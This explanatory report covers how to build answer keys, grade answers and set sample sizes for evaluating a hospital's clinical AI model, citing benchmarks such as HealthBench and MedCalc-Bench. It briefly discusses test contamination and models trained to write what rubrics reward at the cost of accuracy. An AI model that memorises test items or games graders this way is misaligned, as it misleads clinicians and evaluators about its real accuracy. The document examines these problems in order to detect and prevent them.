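Experts should rate the points before they see one another's ratings, because a senior colleague's opinion can sway the others. The best-known procedure for this is the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which RAND, a US research institute, developed with clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. It combines published evidence with expert opinion to judge whether a treatment suits a particular kind of patient.

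Organisers first review the literature and list precisely defined types of patient. Panellists then rate each treatment for each type from 1 (harms clearly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits clearly outweigh harms). The sample form in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues) covers people with severe angina despite the best drug treatment. Panellists rate angioplasty and bypass surgery separately for each combination of narrowed arteries and heart function. After rating alone, panellists meet to discuss the results and then rate everything again, still individually. They do not have to reach a consensus.

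A median of 7 to 9 makes the treatment appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 1 to 3 inappropriate. Disagreement makes it uncertain whatever the median. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the usual definitions. For a panel of eight to ten, agreement means that no more than two members rate outside the three-point band that contains the median. Disagreement means that at least three rate from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9. Two invented sets of ratings show why the median alone is not enough:

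| Nine ratings | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Agreement, so appropriate |
| 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Disagreement, so uncertain |

Discussion seems to help panellists rate consistently. In *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings*, a study of rectal cancer treatment, the share of ratings that made no clinical sense given the same panellist's other ratings fell after discussion from 5.62% to 2.25% for decisions before surgery. In the second round, panellists gave no inconsistent ratings when the two scenarios being compared were on the same page. The hospital group should therefore put similar scenarios side by side on its rating form. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, since a panel may apply the same mistaken rule every time.

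Few hospitals could convene nine specialists for 400 scenarios. The hypothetical group might use a full panel of nine for the 100 scenarios where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, and three raters for the rest. The definitions of agreement above don't fit a panel of three, so those raters should discuss any disagreement.

### How often physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given point. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of answer and point, even though most had only two graders. They were applying points that others had already agreed on, so disagreement about what belongs in the key could be larger.

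Unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of this disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the point being judged for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When the two researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the overall disagreement rate barely changed. Replacing such raters would therefore do little to reduce disagreement among the hospital group's raters.

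Missing information in the question or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Physicians who agree that the evidence is unsettled can also agree that a good answer should admit it, but if a scenario leaves out the patient's kidney function, each rater may silently assume a different value. The group should add whatever facts its raters ask for, except in the 30 scenarios that leave out a decisive fact on purpose, where the key should require the assistant to ask for it. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better scenarios will not remove most of the disagreement.

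Doctors also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall and 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

### Recording each entry

Once the raters have settled an entry, someone has to write down enough for a stranger to check it a year later. This invented entry concerns warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, and the INR, a blood test of how strong its effect is:

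| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Adult on warfarin with an INR of 6.2 and no bleeding; the doctor asks what to do |
| Authority | The group's own anticoagulation protocol, version 3, section 4 |
| Applies to | Adults at the group's US sites |
| Last checked | 1 September 2026 |
| Must contain | Pause warfarin; repeat the test within 24 hours; change the plan if bleeding starts |
| Must avoid | Routine vitamin K by injection |
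| Strength | Weak recommendation |
| Raters | Two physicians and a pharmacist, who agreed after discussing the 24-hour limit |
| Use | Held back |

When a document changes, staff can use the version and section numbers to find every entry that depends on it. The note about the raters is also worth keeping because, if the assistant later recommends a repeat test after 36 hours, graders will know that the experts hesitated over the limit.

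### Wrong keys in published tests

Published benchmarks contain enough errors to change their results. MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test in which models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Its makers had GPT-4 extract the facts and scripts compute the answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited the 1,047 answers in its test section in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) and found that at least 27% were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes.

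The audit began with a language model that looked for faults in the existing answers. The team then had the model recompute every score five times without seeing the original, and accepted a result if at least four runs agreed. Physicians worked out 50 of the scores on which the two versions differed most, without seeing either version. They agreed with the new answer in 74% of these cases and with the original in 20%. Because these were the most disputed cases, the 20% does not measure the accuracy of the whole benchmark. But leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones.

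Errors in an answer key do further damage when a developer trains a model on it. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the original answers and another on the recomputed ones. The second copy scored 13.5 points higher on cases that physicians had labelled. A hospital group can make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it edits the assistant's instructions until a correct answer changes to match a wrong entry in the key.

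*ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about hospital records, reports a worse result from an audit by one emergency physician. Only 44% of the 241 records reviewed had a fully correct reference answer, and 29.5% had one that was outright wrong. None of the reference answers to questions about what had changed was fully correct, because software had confused drugs ordered in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. Expert review before release can catch such faults. In *MedXpertQA* (2025), a set of rewritten exam questions, reviewers corrected 399 text questions with answer options that did not apply and 73 with inconsistent information.

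Suppose the invented assistant answers 376 of the 400 scenarios correctly, but 5% of the answer key is wrong. If the errors are spread randomly through the key and never happen to match the assistant's answers, it will score only about 357.

Nananukul and Kejriwal used a low-effort way to find suspect entries in an answer key. On 107 of 3,076 exam questions, all twelve models in their main comparison disagreed with the key. The researchers flagged those on which at least eight models chose the same answer. For each flagged question, either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake, and an expert has to decide which.

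### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations selected for difficulty. OpenAI generated some with models and obtained others from people who tried to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to write the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, reports that about 30% of the criteria it used describe content to avoid.

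Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test that anyone can run, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who is afraid of starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for referring her to a professional about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that ignores her fear of needles and invents a fact, but does everything else right, would get 8 (5 + 7 + 4 − 8) of the 22 possible points, or 36%.

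By Inspect Evals' count, 39% of HealthBench's points concern completeness, 33% concern accuracy, and the rest cover matters such as communication, so a HealthBench score is not an accuracy rate. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 13%, which probably reflects the rubrics' emphasis on completeness more than the physicians' knowledge.

OpenAI followed this in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own work. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, reports that the company chose 525 conversations from 15,079 candidates. At least three physicians worked on each conversation. One wrote the conversation and its rubric, another reviewed them, and anything still unclear was settled in a final stage. OpenAI made difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. About a third of the conversations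 came from physicians trying to provoke errors, and the rest came from ordinary use.

Long answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The size of the penalty seems about right. Setting GPT-5.4 to write longer answers added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points before the penalty, and the penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points.

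The Decoder reports these scores from the launch:

| System or group, April 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access, but no AI | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

These scores are now out of date. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, available to free users, performed about as well as its latest frontier models on a combination of health tests that included HealthBench Professional.

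More than half of ChatGPT for Clinicians' overall lead over physicians in OpenMFM came from writing and documentation, which made up 27% of the test. It scored 64.1 on those tasks, compared with 32.1 for the physicians. On consultations about diagnosis and treatment, it scored 51.0 to the physicians' 42.7 and did no better than GPT-5.4 alone. The consultation scores are the relevant ones for the invented hospital assistant, which answers clinical questions.

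A score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of answers were wrong. According to OpenAI, physicians who tried the product in their daily work before launch rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. Most of those conversations weren't chosen to be hard, and a general rating of "safe and accurate" is much easier to get than every point in a rubric.

### When a developer builds the test

OpenAI chose the conversations, had the rubrics written, graded the answers with its own model and reported that its product came first. It may have favoured itself, intentionally or not. A company's idea of a good answer shapes both its product and its rubrics, so its product may fit the rubrics better than an equally accurate rival would.

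Choosing items that its own models fail has the opposite effect. Suppose two equally good models each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, and 80 of these failures are the same. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 60%. OpenAI's selection was much milder than in this invented example. OpenMFM notes that physicians judged difficulty by how well OpenAI's models answered, which may distort comparisons with other companies' models. The selection probably made OpenAI's models look worse relative to rivals and to physicians, while the design of the rubrics may have made them look better. The published scores don't show which effect was larger.

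OpenAI has a reasonable case. Few other organisations could pay for so much of physicians' time or collect thousands of real conversations between clinicians and a model. It published the test and, according to The Decoder, points to outside evaluations, such as Stanford's MedHELM, in which its models also rank at the top. In a comparison that did not depend on rubric scores, a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both older models and physicians, though OpenAI organised that study too. Outsiders received the original HealthBench well. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against physician-written points was "a very good way" to do such evaluations.

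When a developer publishes its benchmark, outsiders can check the scores it reports. Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with a different judge model and got the same score for GPT-4o as OpenAI had, 32%, but about 50% for a later model, o3, instead of 60%. The o3 rerun used only 250 conversations, and the weaker judge may also explain some of the difference. A rerun cannot correct problems with the choice of conversations or of what earns points. A hospital should treat a developer's score as a reason to try a product, but base the decision to release it on tests with the hospital's own scenarios.

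### Contamination and held-back items

Contamination means test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then repeat the answer to a question it was trained on without being able to handle a new patient with the same problem. The risk is high for published tests, because websites copy them and developers collect training text from the web.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination in three sets of medical exam questions by showing models only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The two best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. The test can err in both directions, since a good model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive choices, and a model may fail to reconstruct a question it has seen.

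On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without choices. If memory caused the whole gap, a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions would gain about two points on the multiple-choice version and between three and four points without choices. Contamination of this kind is therefore too small to explain most of the models' success on these exams, but it could easily change the ranking of models that are a point apart.

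Held-back items test for contamination more directly. On NOHARM, the deliberately contaminated models did well only on the published cases. If the invented hospital group holds back 100 of its 400 scenarios, it should choose them at random within each kind of scenario so that the two parts are equally hard. With only 100 items held back, a gap of a few points between the scores on the two parts could be chance, but a gap of 20 points would need an explanation.

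When staff test a model that runs on the developer's computers, they send it the scenarios. To preserve secrecy, the contract should forbid the developer to keep the scenarios or train on them. The answer key should leave the hospital only if a judge model needs it, and then under the same terms. If staff change the assistant's instructions after studying its mistakes on a held-back scenario, they should move that scenario to the open part and write a replacement.

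A developer can train a model to write the kind of answer that rubrics reward, and held-back items do not expose this because the training raises scores on published and held-back items alike. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

### Expert hours for 400 scenarios

The cost depends mostly on how many experts look at each entry. All the figures in this estimate for the hospital group are invented, apart from one rate from HealthBench:

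| Work | Assumption | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Find the authority and write the points | One expert, 30 minutes for each scenario | 200 |
| Rate the points independently | Three experts, 10 minutes each | 200 |
| Settle disagreements | Three experts, 8 minutes each, 300 scenarios | 120 |
| Check and record the final entry | One expert, 6 minutes | 40 |
| Total | | 560 |

It seems plausible that 300 scenarios would need discussion. If each scenario has five points and raters split on 22.5% of the points, as physicians did in HealthBench, about 72% of scenarios would have at least one split, assuming the splits are independent. At $150 an hour, the whole key would cost $84,000. Using a nine-member panel for the 100 most dangerous scenarios, with two rounds of rating at five minutes a scenario and a one-day meeting, would add about 140 hours.

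The group could save time by borrowing the approach of Ye and colleagues. A model would answer each scenario several times from the chosen authority, and three experts would review only the entries where its answers differed from one another or from the draft key. One expert would check the rest. Some errors could escape the fuller review, because a model can make the same mistake as the draft, especially if a model wrote the draft. In the 50 disputed MedCalc-Bench cases, physicians rejected about a quarter of the recomputed answers even after four of five runs had agreed. The group should also send all three experts a random sample of the undisputed entries, and widen the review if they find many errors.

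## Grading the answers

Once the answer key is finished, the hospital group runs its 400 scenarios and gets 400 answers, many of them several paragraphs long. Experts can read each answer and judge it as a whole, or a grader can mark it against the rubric point by point. Software can also split the answer into single claims and check each one against a source. A judge model, or a panel of them, can also do the grading. Evaluators often combine these methods. In HealthBench, for example, a judge model applies a rubric that physicians wrote.

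### Four ways to grade a long answer

The costs below are invented and assume $150 for an hour of an expert's time and one cent for each request to a model.

| Method | Work for 400 answers | Cost | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Two experts, 6 minutes each per answer | $12,000 | Experts split on borderline answers |
| Rubric points | One expert, 4 minutes per answer | $4,000 | Misses errors that no point mentions |
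| Claims checked against sources | 8,000 claims, two requests each; an expert spends 3 minutes on each of the 400 flagged | $3,160 | Flags true claims and misses omissions |
| Judge model | 2,000 rubric points; an expert grades 200 answers to check the judge | $3,020 | Favours long or fluent answers, and can share the gaps of the model it grades |

Nearly all of the judge's cost is the expert's time. If the group reruns the test and the check on the judge is still valid, grading costs $20 with the judge or another $12,000 with two experts.

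**Expert reading.** One expert reads the question and answer, decides whether a clinician could safely act on the answer, and records each error and its severity. A second expert does the same without seeing the first verdict, and a third settles any disagreement. Experts can notice errors that nobody anticipated, but they disagree even about known ones. Farrow and colleagues showed reviewers pairs of answers that differed by one planted error. In 69.2% of pairs, two reviewers agreed on whether the error would change diagnosis or treatment. Agreement rose to 84% when the analysis left out four kinds of error, such as overconfidence, that may do harm without changing the clinical decision. The hospital group should therefore ask its experts about overconfidence separately.

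When an answer is graded with a rubric, the grader decides whether it meets each point, and a program adds up the score. Precise points matter most when the grader is weak. Farrow and colleagues had three judge models mark 490 pairs of correct and false answers. With one generic rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the marking. Detailed rubrics reduced the differences between models. When the team removed the points that checked specific facts, the share of hard pairs in which both answers got the same score rose from 3.6% to 39%.

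**Claim checking.** A model splits the answer into claims, turns each claim into a search query, and decides whether the retrieved text supports it. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of original and altered answers that the rubric had scored the same. The method caught about 78% of the errors planted in the altered answers, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the originals, and nobody checked whether those claims were wrong. Results may also depend on which model splits the answer, since one model can extract up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as another. The method can't catch omissions, such as a missing allergy warning, because it checks only the claims an answer makes.

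A **judge model** receives the question, the answer and usually one rubric point, and replies "met" or "not met" with a short reason. A panel repeats this with several models and takes the majority verdict, or the median if they give scores. Judges that write fluently about medicine can still misread it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes judges that confused long-standing conditions with new diagnoses and so overstated how well a model had done, and others that invented flaws in the answers they were grading.

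### Measuring agreement

Before relying on any grader, the group needs to know how far its verdicts match those of others. The share of identical verdicts is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 50 of 1,000 answers as wrong, and 25 answers receive both flags:

| Invented counts | Second grader flags | Second grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
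| First grader passes | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 answers, or 95%, yet each grader confirmed only half of the other's flags. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each grader flagged 5% of answers at random, they would both flag 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A grader who passed every answer would agree with either of these two on 95% of answers, but kappa would be 0.

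Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the two graders had each flagged 500 answers, 475 of them the same, they would again have agreed on 95%, but kappa would have been 0.90. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement because kappa can be low when one verdict dominates, even if judges usually agree. The group should publish all four counts so that readers can calculate either statistic.

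The F1 score and Krippendorff's alpha are also common in this field. The F1 score for flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both graders, here 50 ÷ 100, or 0.50. The same calculation for passes gives 0.97, and the average of the two scores, called macro-F1, is 0.74. Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but also works for numerical scores and for more than two graders. By convention, an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good.

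### How closely judges match physicians

Some of the strongest evidence for grading with a panel of models comes from a narrow task. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had AI systems write discharge summaries for 30 patients at Stanford Health Care. Senior physicians named three facts that each summary had to include, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Ten models voted on whether each fact was there. Seven physicians independently answered the same question, and their majority vote served as the reference.

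| System that wrote the summaries | Panel's kappa with the seven-physician majority | Panel's lead over an average single physician |
|---|---|---|
| Based on GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Based on DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

For the single-physician figure, the team compared each physician with the majority of the other six, which gave an average kappa of 0.67 on the GPT-4o summaries. The team set out to show that the panel was no more than 0.10 worse than one physician, and did so for both systems. The panel scored higher than a single physician on both, but the study did not show that it was better, because with only 90 facts per system the 95% intervals for both differences included zero. A cheaper panel of three models also met the 0.10 standard on the GPT-4o summaries.

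Finding a named fact in a text is easier than deciding whether advice suits a patient. The panel would also miss an invented drug in the summary if it was unrelated to the three facts. It did check for contradictions of those facts, and caught a summary that described a switch between two anticoagulants as a new prescription. But the comparison with the seven physicians covered only whether facts were present. For the hospital group, this evidence supports asking a panel "Does the answer say to repeat the INR test within 24 hours?" much more than "Is this answer safe?"

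OpenAI validated HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, on less clear-cut questions by comparing its verdicts with the same physician verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas later analysed. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.709, so it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded answers and got 0.707. Since 77% of the verdicts in that data were "met", a grader that marked everything "met" would score roughly 0.44.

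This validation used only 34 general points that HealthBench applies to many conversations. Of the 41,180 points in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% each applied to only one conversation. The judge may grade these specific points more accurately because they depend less on its own knowledge, but the 0.709 figure was not measured on them.

Whether a judge matches physicians also depends on the sample. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians on 52 of the original English cases, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another. On the Japanese answers, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51.

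Li and colleagues' review gives a wider range of results:

| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with experts | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These rows cover a small part of the 134 studies, and researchers may be less likely to publish results for a judge that failed. Judges generally did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones such as counselling. Agreement also depends on what the judge is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Another had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts and 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge's agreement figure from someone else's task will hold for its own.

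The hospital group can, however, copy the protocol from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Three senior physicians who had not written the rubrics marked 159 answers, three for each of 53 conditions, without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. The judge passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% interval included their average. The second criterion is too generous, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes passing easier. The hospital group should instead set a minimum in advance and require the judge's score itself to reach it.

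### When judges disagree about scores

Judges agree less when they have to give a score. Nasser (2026), in *Evaluative Fingerprints*, had nine judge models score 120 items of video content three times each. Each judge was fairly consistent with itself, but there was almost no agreement across judges (alpha = 0.042). Their scoring patterns were so stable that a program could identify the judge from the scores alone 77.1% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern, with a judge repeating its own verdict 86% of the time and different judges agreeing 76% of the time. Rerunning one judge therefore tests only its consistency and won't reveal an error it makes every time, such as misgrading answers about a particular drug.

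In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa found similar differences in medicine. They gave a small model, Ministral-14B, 3,000 questions from medical exams and research abstracts. Five models, including Ministral, then scored the 2,849 non-blank answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy. This took 35 requests per answer. The researchers called an answer critical if the median of the five models' scores for any kind of harm was at least 0.4.

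The strictest judge, Gemma3-27B, gave an average score of 0.158, more than twice Ministral's 0.072. Yet these two had the highest correlation of any pair (0.53), so they tended to rate the same answers as worse. Another judge, built for writing code, scored false information at only 0.40 times the panel's average. Taking the median score limits the influence of one such judge, but it can't correct a mistake that three of the five judges share.

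By this rule, 13.4% of the answers to US licensing-exam questions counted as critical. No physicians labelled the answers, so nobody knows how many of the critical ones were dangerous. The judges' instructions also described scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "acceptable", so an answer could count as critical on scores that meant only minor concerns. The rule is useful for choosing answers for physicians to read, but its rates don't measure how often the answers are wrong.

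Differences in strictness don't explain every disagreement between judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges score 200 samples on several measures. On one measure, agreement between the judges (alpha) was only 0.42. Their rankings of the answers were no more consistent than their scores, whereas judges who differed only in strictness would have ranked the answers alike.

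In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of questions about images, four judges did agree on scores, with an alpha of 0.867 on 250 answers. However, the researchers chose equal numbers of answers from each part of the scale, which tends to raise alpha because very good and very bad answers are easy to tell apart. The judges also came from only two developers. The hospital group would be safer asking judges for yes-or-no verdicts on specific points than for a score between 0 and 1, and should check how well the judges agree either way.

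### Correcting a judge's count

A judge's errors don't cancel out. Suppose the hospital group wants to know how many answers are wrong, and its judge flags 7% of them. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. The flags include some wrong answers and some correct ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

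Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 7% of answers as wrong, the true error rate is (0.07 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 2.7%. In 1,000 answers, about 27 are wrong, and the judge flags about 21 of them. It also flags about 49 correct answers, so about seven in ten flags are false alarms.

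When errors are rare, the result is very sensitive to specificity:

| Specificity (invented, with 7% flagged and sensitivity 0.80) | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 3.9% |

A difference of two percentage points in specificity nearly triples the estimate, and only expert labels can establish which row is right. If experts found 200 answers correct and the judge passed 190 of them, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.97, which would put the error rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, the group would need about 1,800 answers that experts had found correct.

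The formula can give a negative rate. If the judge flagged only 4% of answers, a specificity of 0.95 would imply a true rate of −1.3%, because false alarms alone should have produced 5%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists this as a limitation of the method. In practice, a negative rate means that the specificity estimate is wrong or the sample is too small.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in AI agents handling transactions. As a rough illustration, it calculates that if such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be 29% to 56%. If the judge flagged almost no cases, its results would barely narrow the range of possible defect rates.

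Estimating sensitivity requires wrong answers, and a random sample contains few. At a true error rate of 2.7%, 200 random answers would include about five. The group can add wrong answers from earlier versions of the assistant or plant errors in good answers, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of comments on scientific papers to check a judge that decided whether two comments made the same point. The judge recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones. The paper's final interval included the uncertainty in both rates, and the hospital group's should too.

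With so much expert labelling, the group might do better without the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a condition that a judge must meet to improve on expert grading alone. With the invented figures here, the judge fails it. If the experts simply graded a random sample of answers, the estimated error rate would have less than a third of the variance it would have if the same number of labels were used to calibrate the judge. If the judge's specificity were 0.99, using it would be slightly better. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on a set of human preferences between chatbots met the condition, though a judge did on an easier set.

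The judge is still useful for finding errors. An expert who read the 70 flagged answers in the example, and not the other 930, would find about 21 of the 27 wrong answers. The group can also reuse the calibration for later tests, even if the assistant's error rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing it for a different answering model relies on the same assumption.

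A team can also miss one bad rubric point if it looks only at sensitivity and specificity for the whole test. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects an answer on each point, so that the team knows which points to rewrite.

### Long answers, related models and new judge versions

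A judge's error rates can change with the style of the answers. Li and colleagues describe judges that preferred longer answers, or mistook clear organisation for completeness or a confident tone for expertise. A longer answer may deserve more points because it covers more, so a correlation between length and score does not prove bias. The group could test for length bias by padding some answers with harmless repetition and checking whether the padded versions score higher than the originals. When a judge compares two answers, the group should also run the comparison in both orders, since some judges favour whichever answer comes first.

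A judge may also be too lenient with models from its own family. Models that share training data can share gaps, so a judge that has learned an outdated dose may accept it in an answer. Writing the current dose into the rubric reduces this risk, because the judge can check the answer against it instead of relying on training. In *No-Harm-Jury*, the most lenient judge was Ministral, the model that had written the answers. That is consistent with favouritism, but the study had no answers from other models, so Ministral may be lenient with every model. When the judge and an answering model share a developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that model's rank under a second judge. The hospital group could use a judge from a different developer and have experts check a sample of its verdicts.

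Replacing the judge can change the scores even when the new judge agrees well with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains clinical models, used Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1 as its judge on HealthBench. Gemma's agreement with physicians scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians' agreement with one another. But it gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points more on the hardest questions. The difference varied with the kind of rubric point, so subtracting a constant would not make the scores comparable.

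If the judge changed between June, when the invented assistant scored 88%, and September, when it scored 91%, the group could not tell whether the assistant had improved. The group should keep the judge's exact version, instructions and settings the same, and store every answer it grades. If the developer withdraws the judge, the group can have the replacement grade the stored answers again. Experts should then label a fresh sample of answers to estimate the new judge's sensitivity and specificity. The sample should include answers on which the two judges agree, since both can make the same mistake.

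## How many cases a release decision needs

Suppose the hospital group's assistant answers 368 of its 400 scenarios correctly, or 92%. This result, like all the assistant's results here, is hypothetical. A different 400 scenarios of the same kinds would probably have given a slightly different score. The group needs to know how much the score could vary before deciding whether to release, restrict or withhold the assistant.

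### The interval around a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger collection of similar questions. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one draw to the next:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the assistant, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400), or about 1.36 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or ±2.7 points, so it runs from 89.3% to 94.7%. Halving its width would take four times as many scenarios.

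The formula is unreliable for small groups of scenarios. If the assistant handled all 30 out-of-scope scenarios correctly, p(1 − p) would be zero and the interval would have no width, as if a mistake were impossible. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. For 368 out of 400, it runs from 88.9% to 94.3%, which is close to the formula's interval.

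These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling scenarios. A wrong answer key or a judge model that accepts wrong answers biases the score, and adding scenarios won't correct that.

### When the test finds no severe errors

An assistant that makes no severe errors in the test may still have a true severe-error rate above zero. If its true rate is p, it gets through n independent cases without a severe error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper 95% limit on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. The rule works for samples of more than 30.

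| Independent cases, none with a severe error | Upper limit on the true rate | Severe errors a month at that rate, in 50,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 375 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The limit applies to the test's mix of questions, which is harder than ordinary use, so the rate in use is probably lower.

The last column depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also converts rates to incidents, using three definitions of failure. One model in its tests, GPT-OSS, wrote gibberish 6.1% of the time. Counting gibberish as a failure would add about 3,050 failures a month at the hospital's volume.

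Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 answer-key entries, which would cost $630,000 at $210 each, using the earlier invented costs. A good system could also easily fail the test. If it made one severe error in every 3,000 answers, a third of the limit, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through all 3,000 cases without one. If the group allowed one severe error, it would need about 4,740 cases to rule out the same rate.

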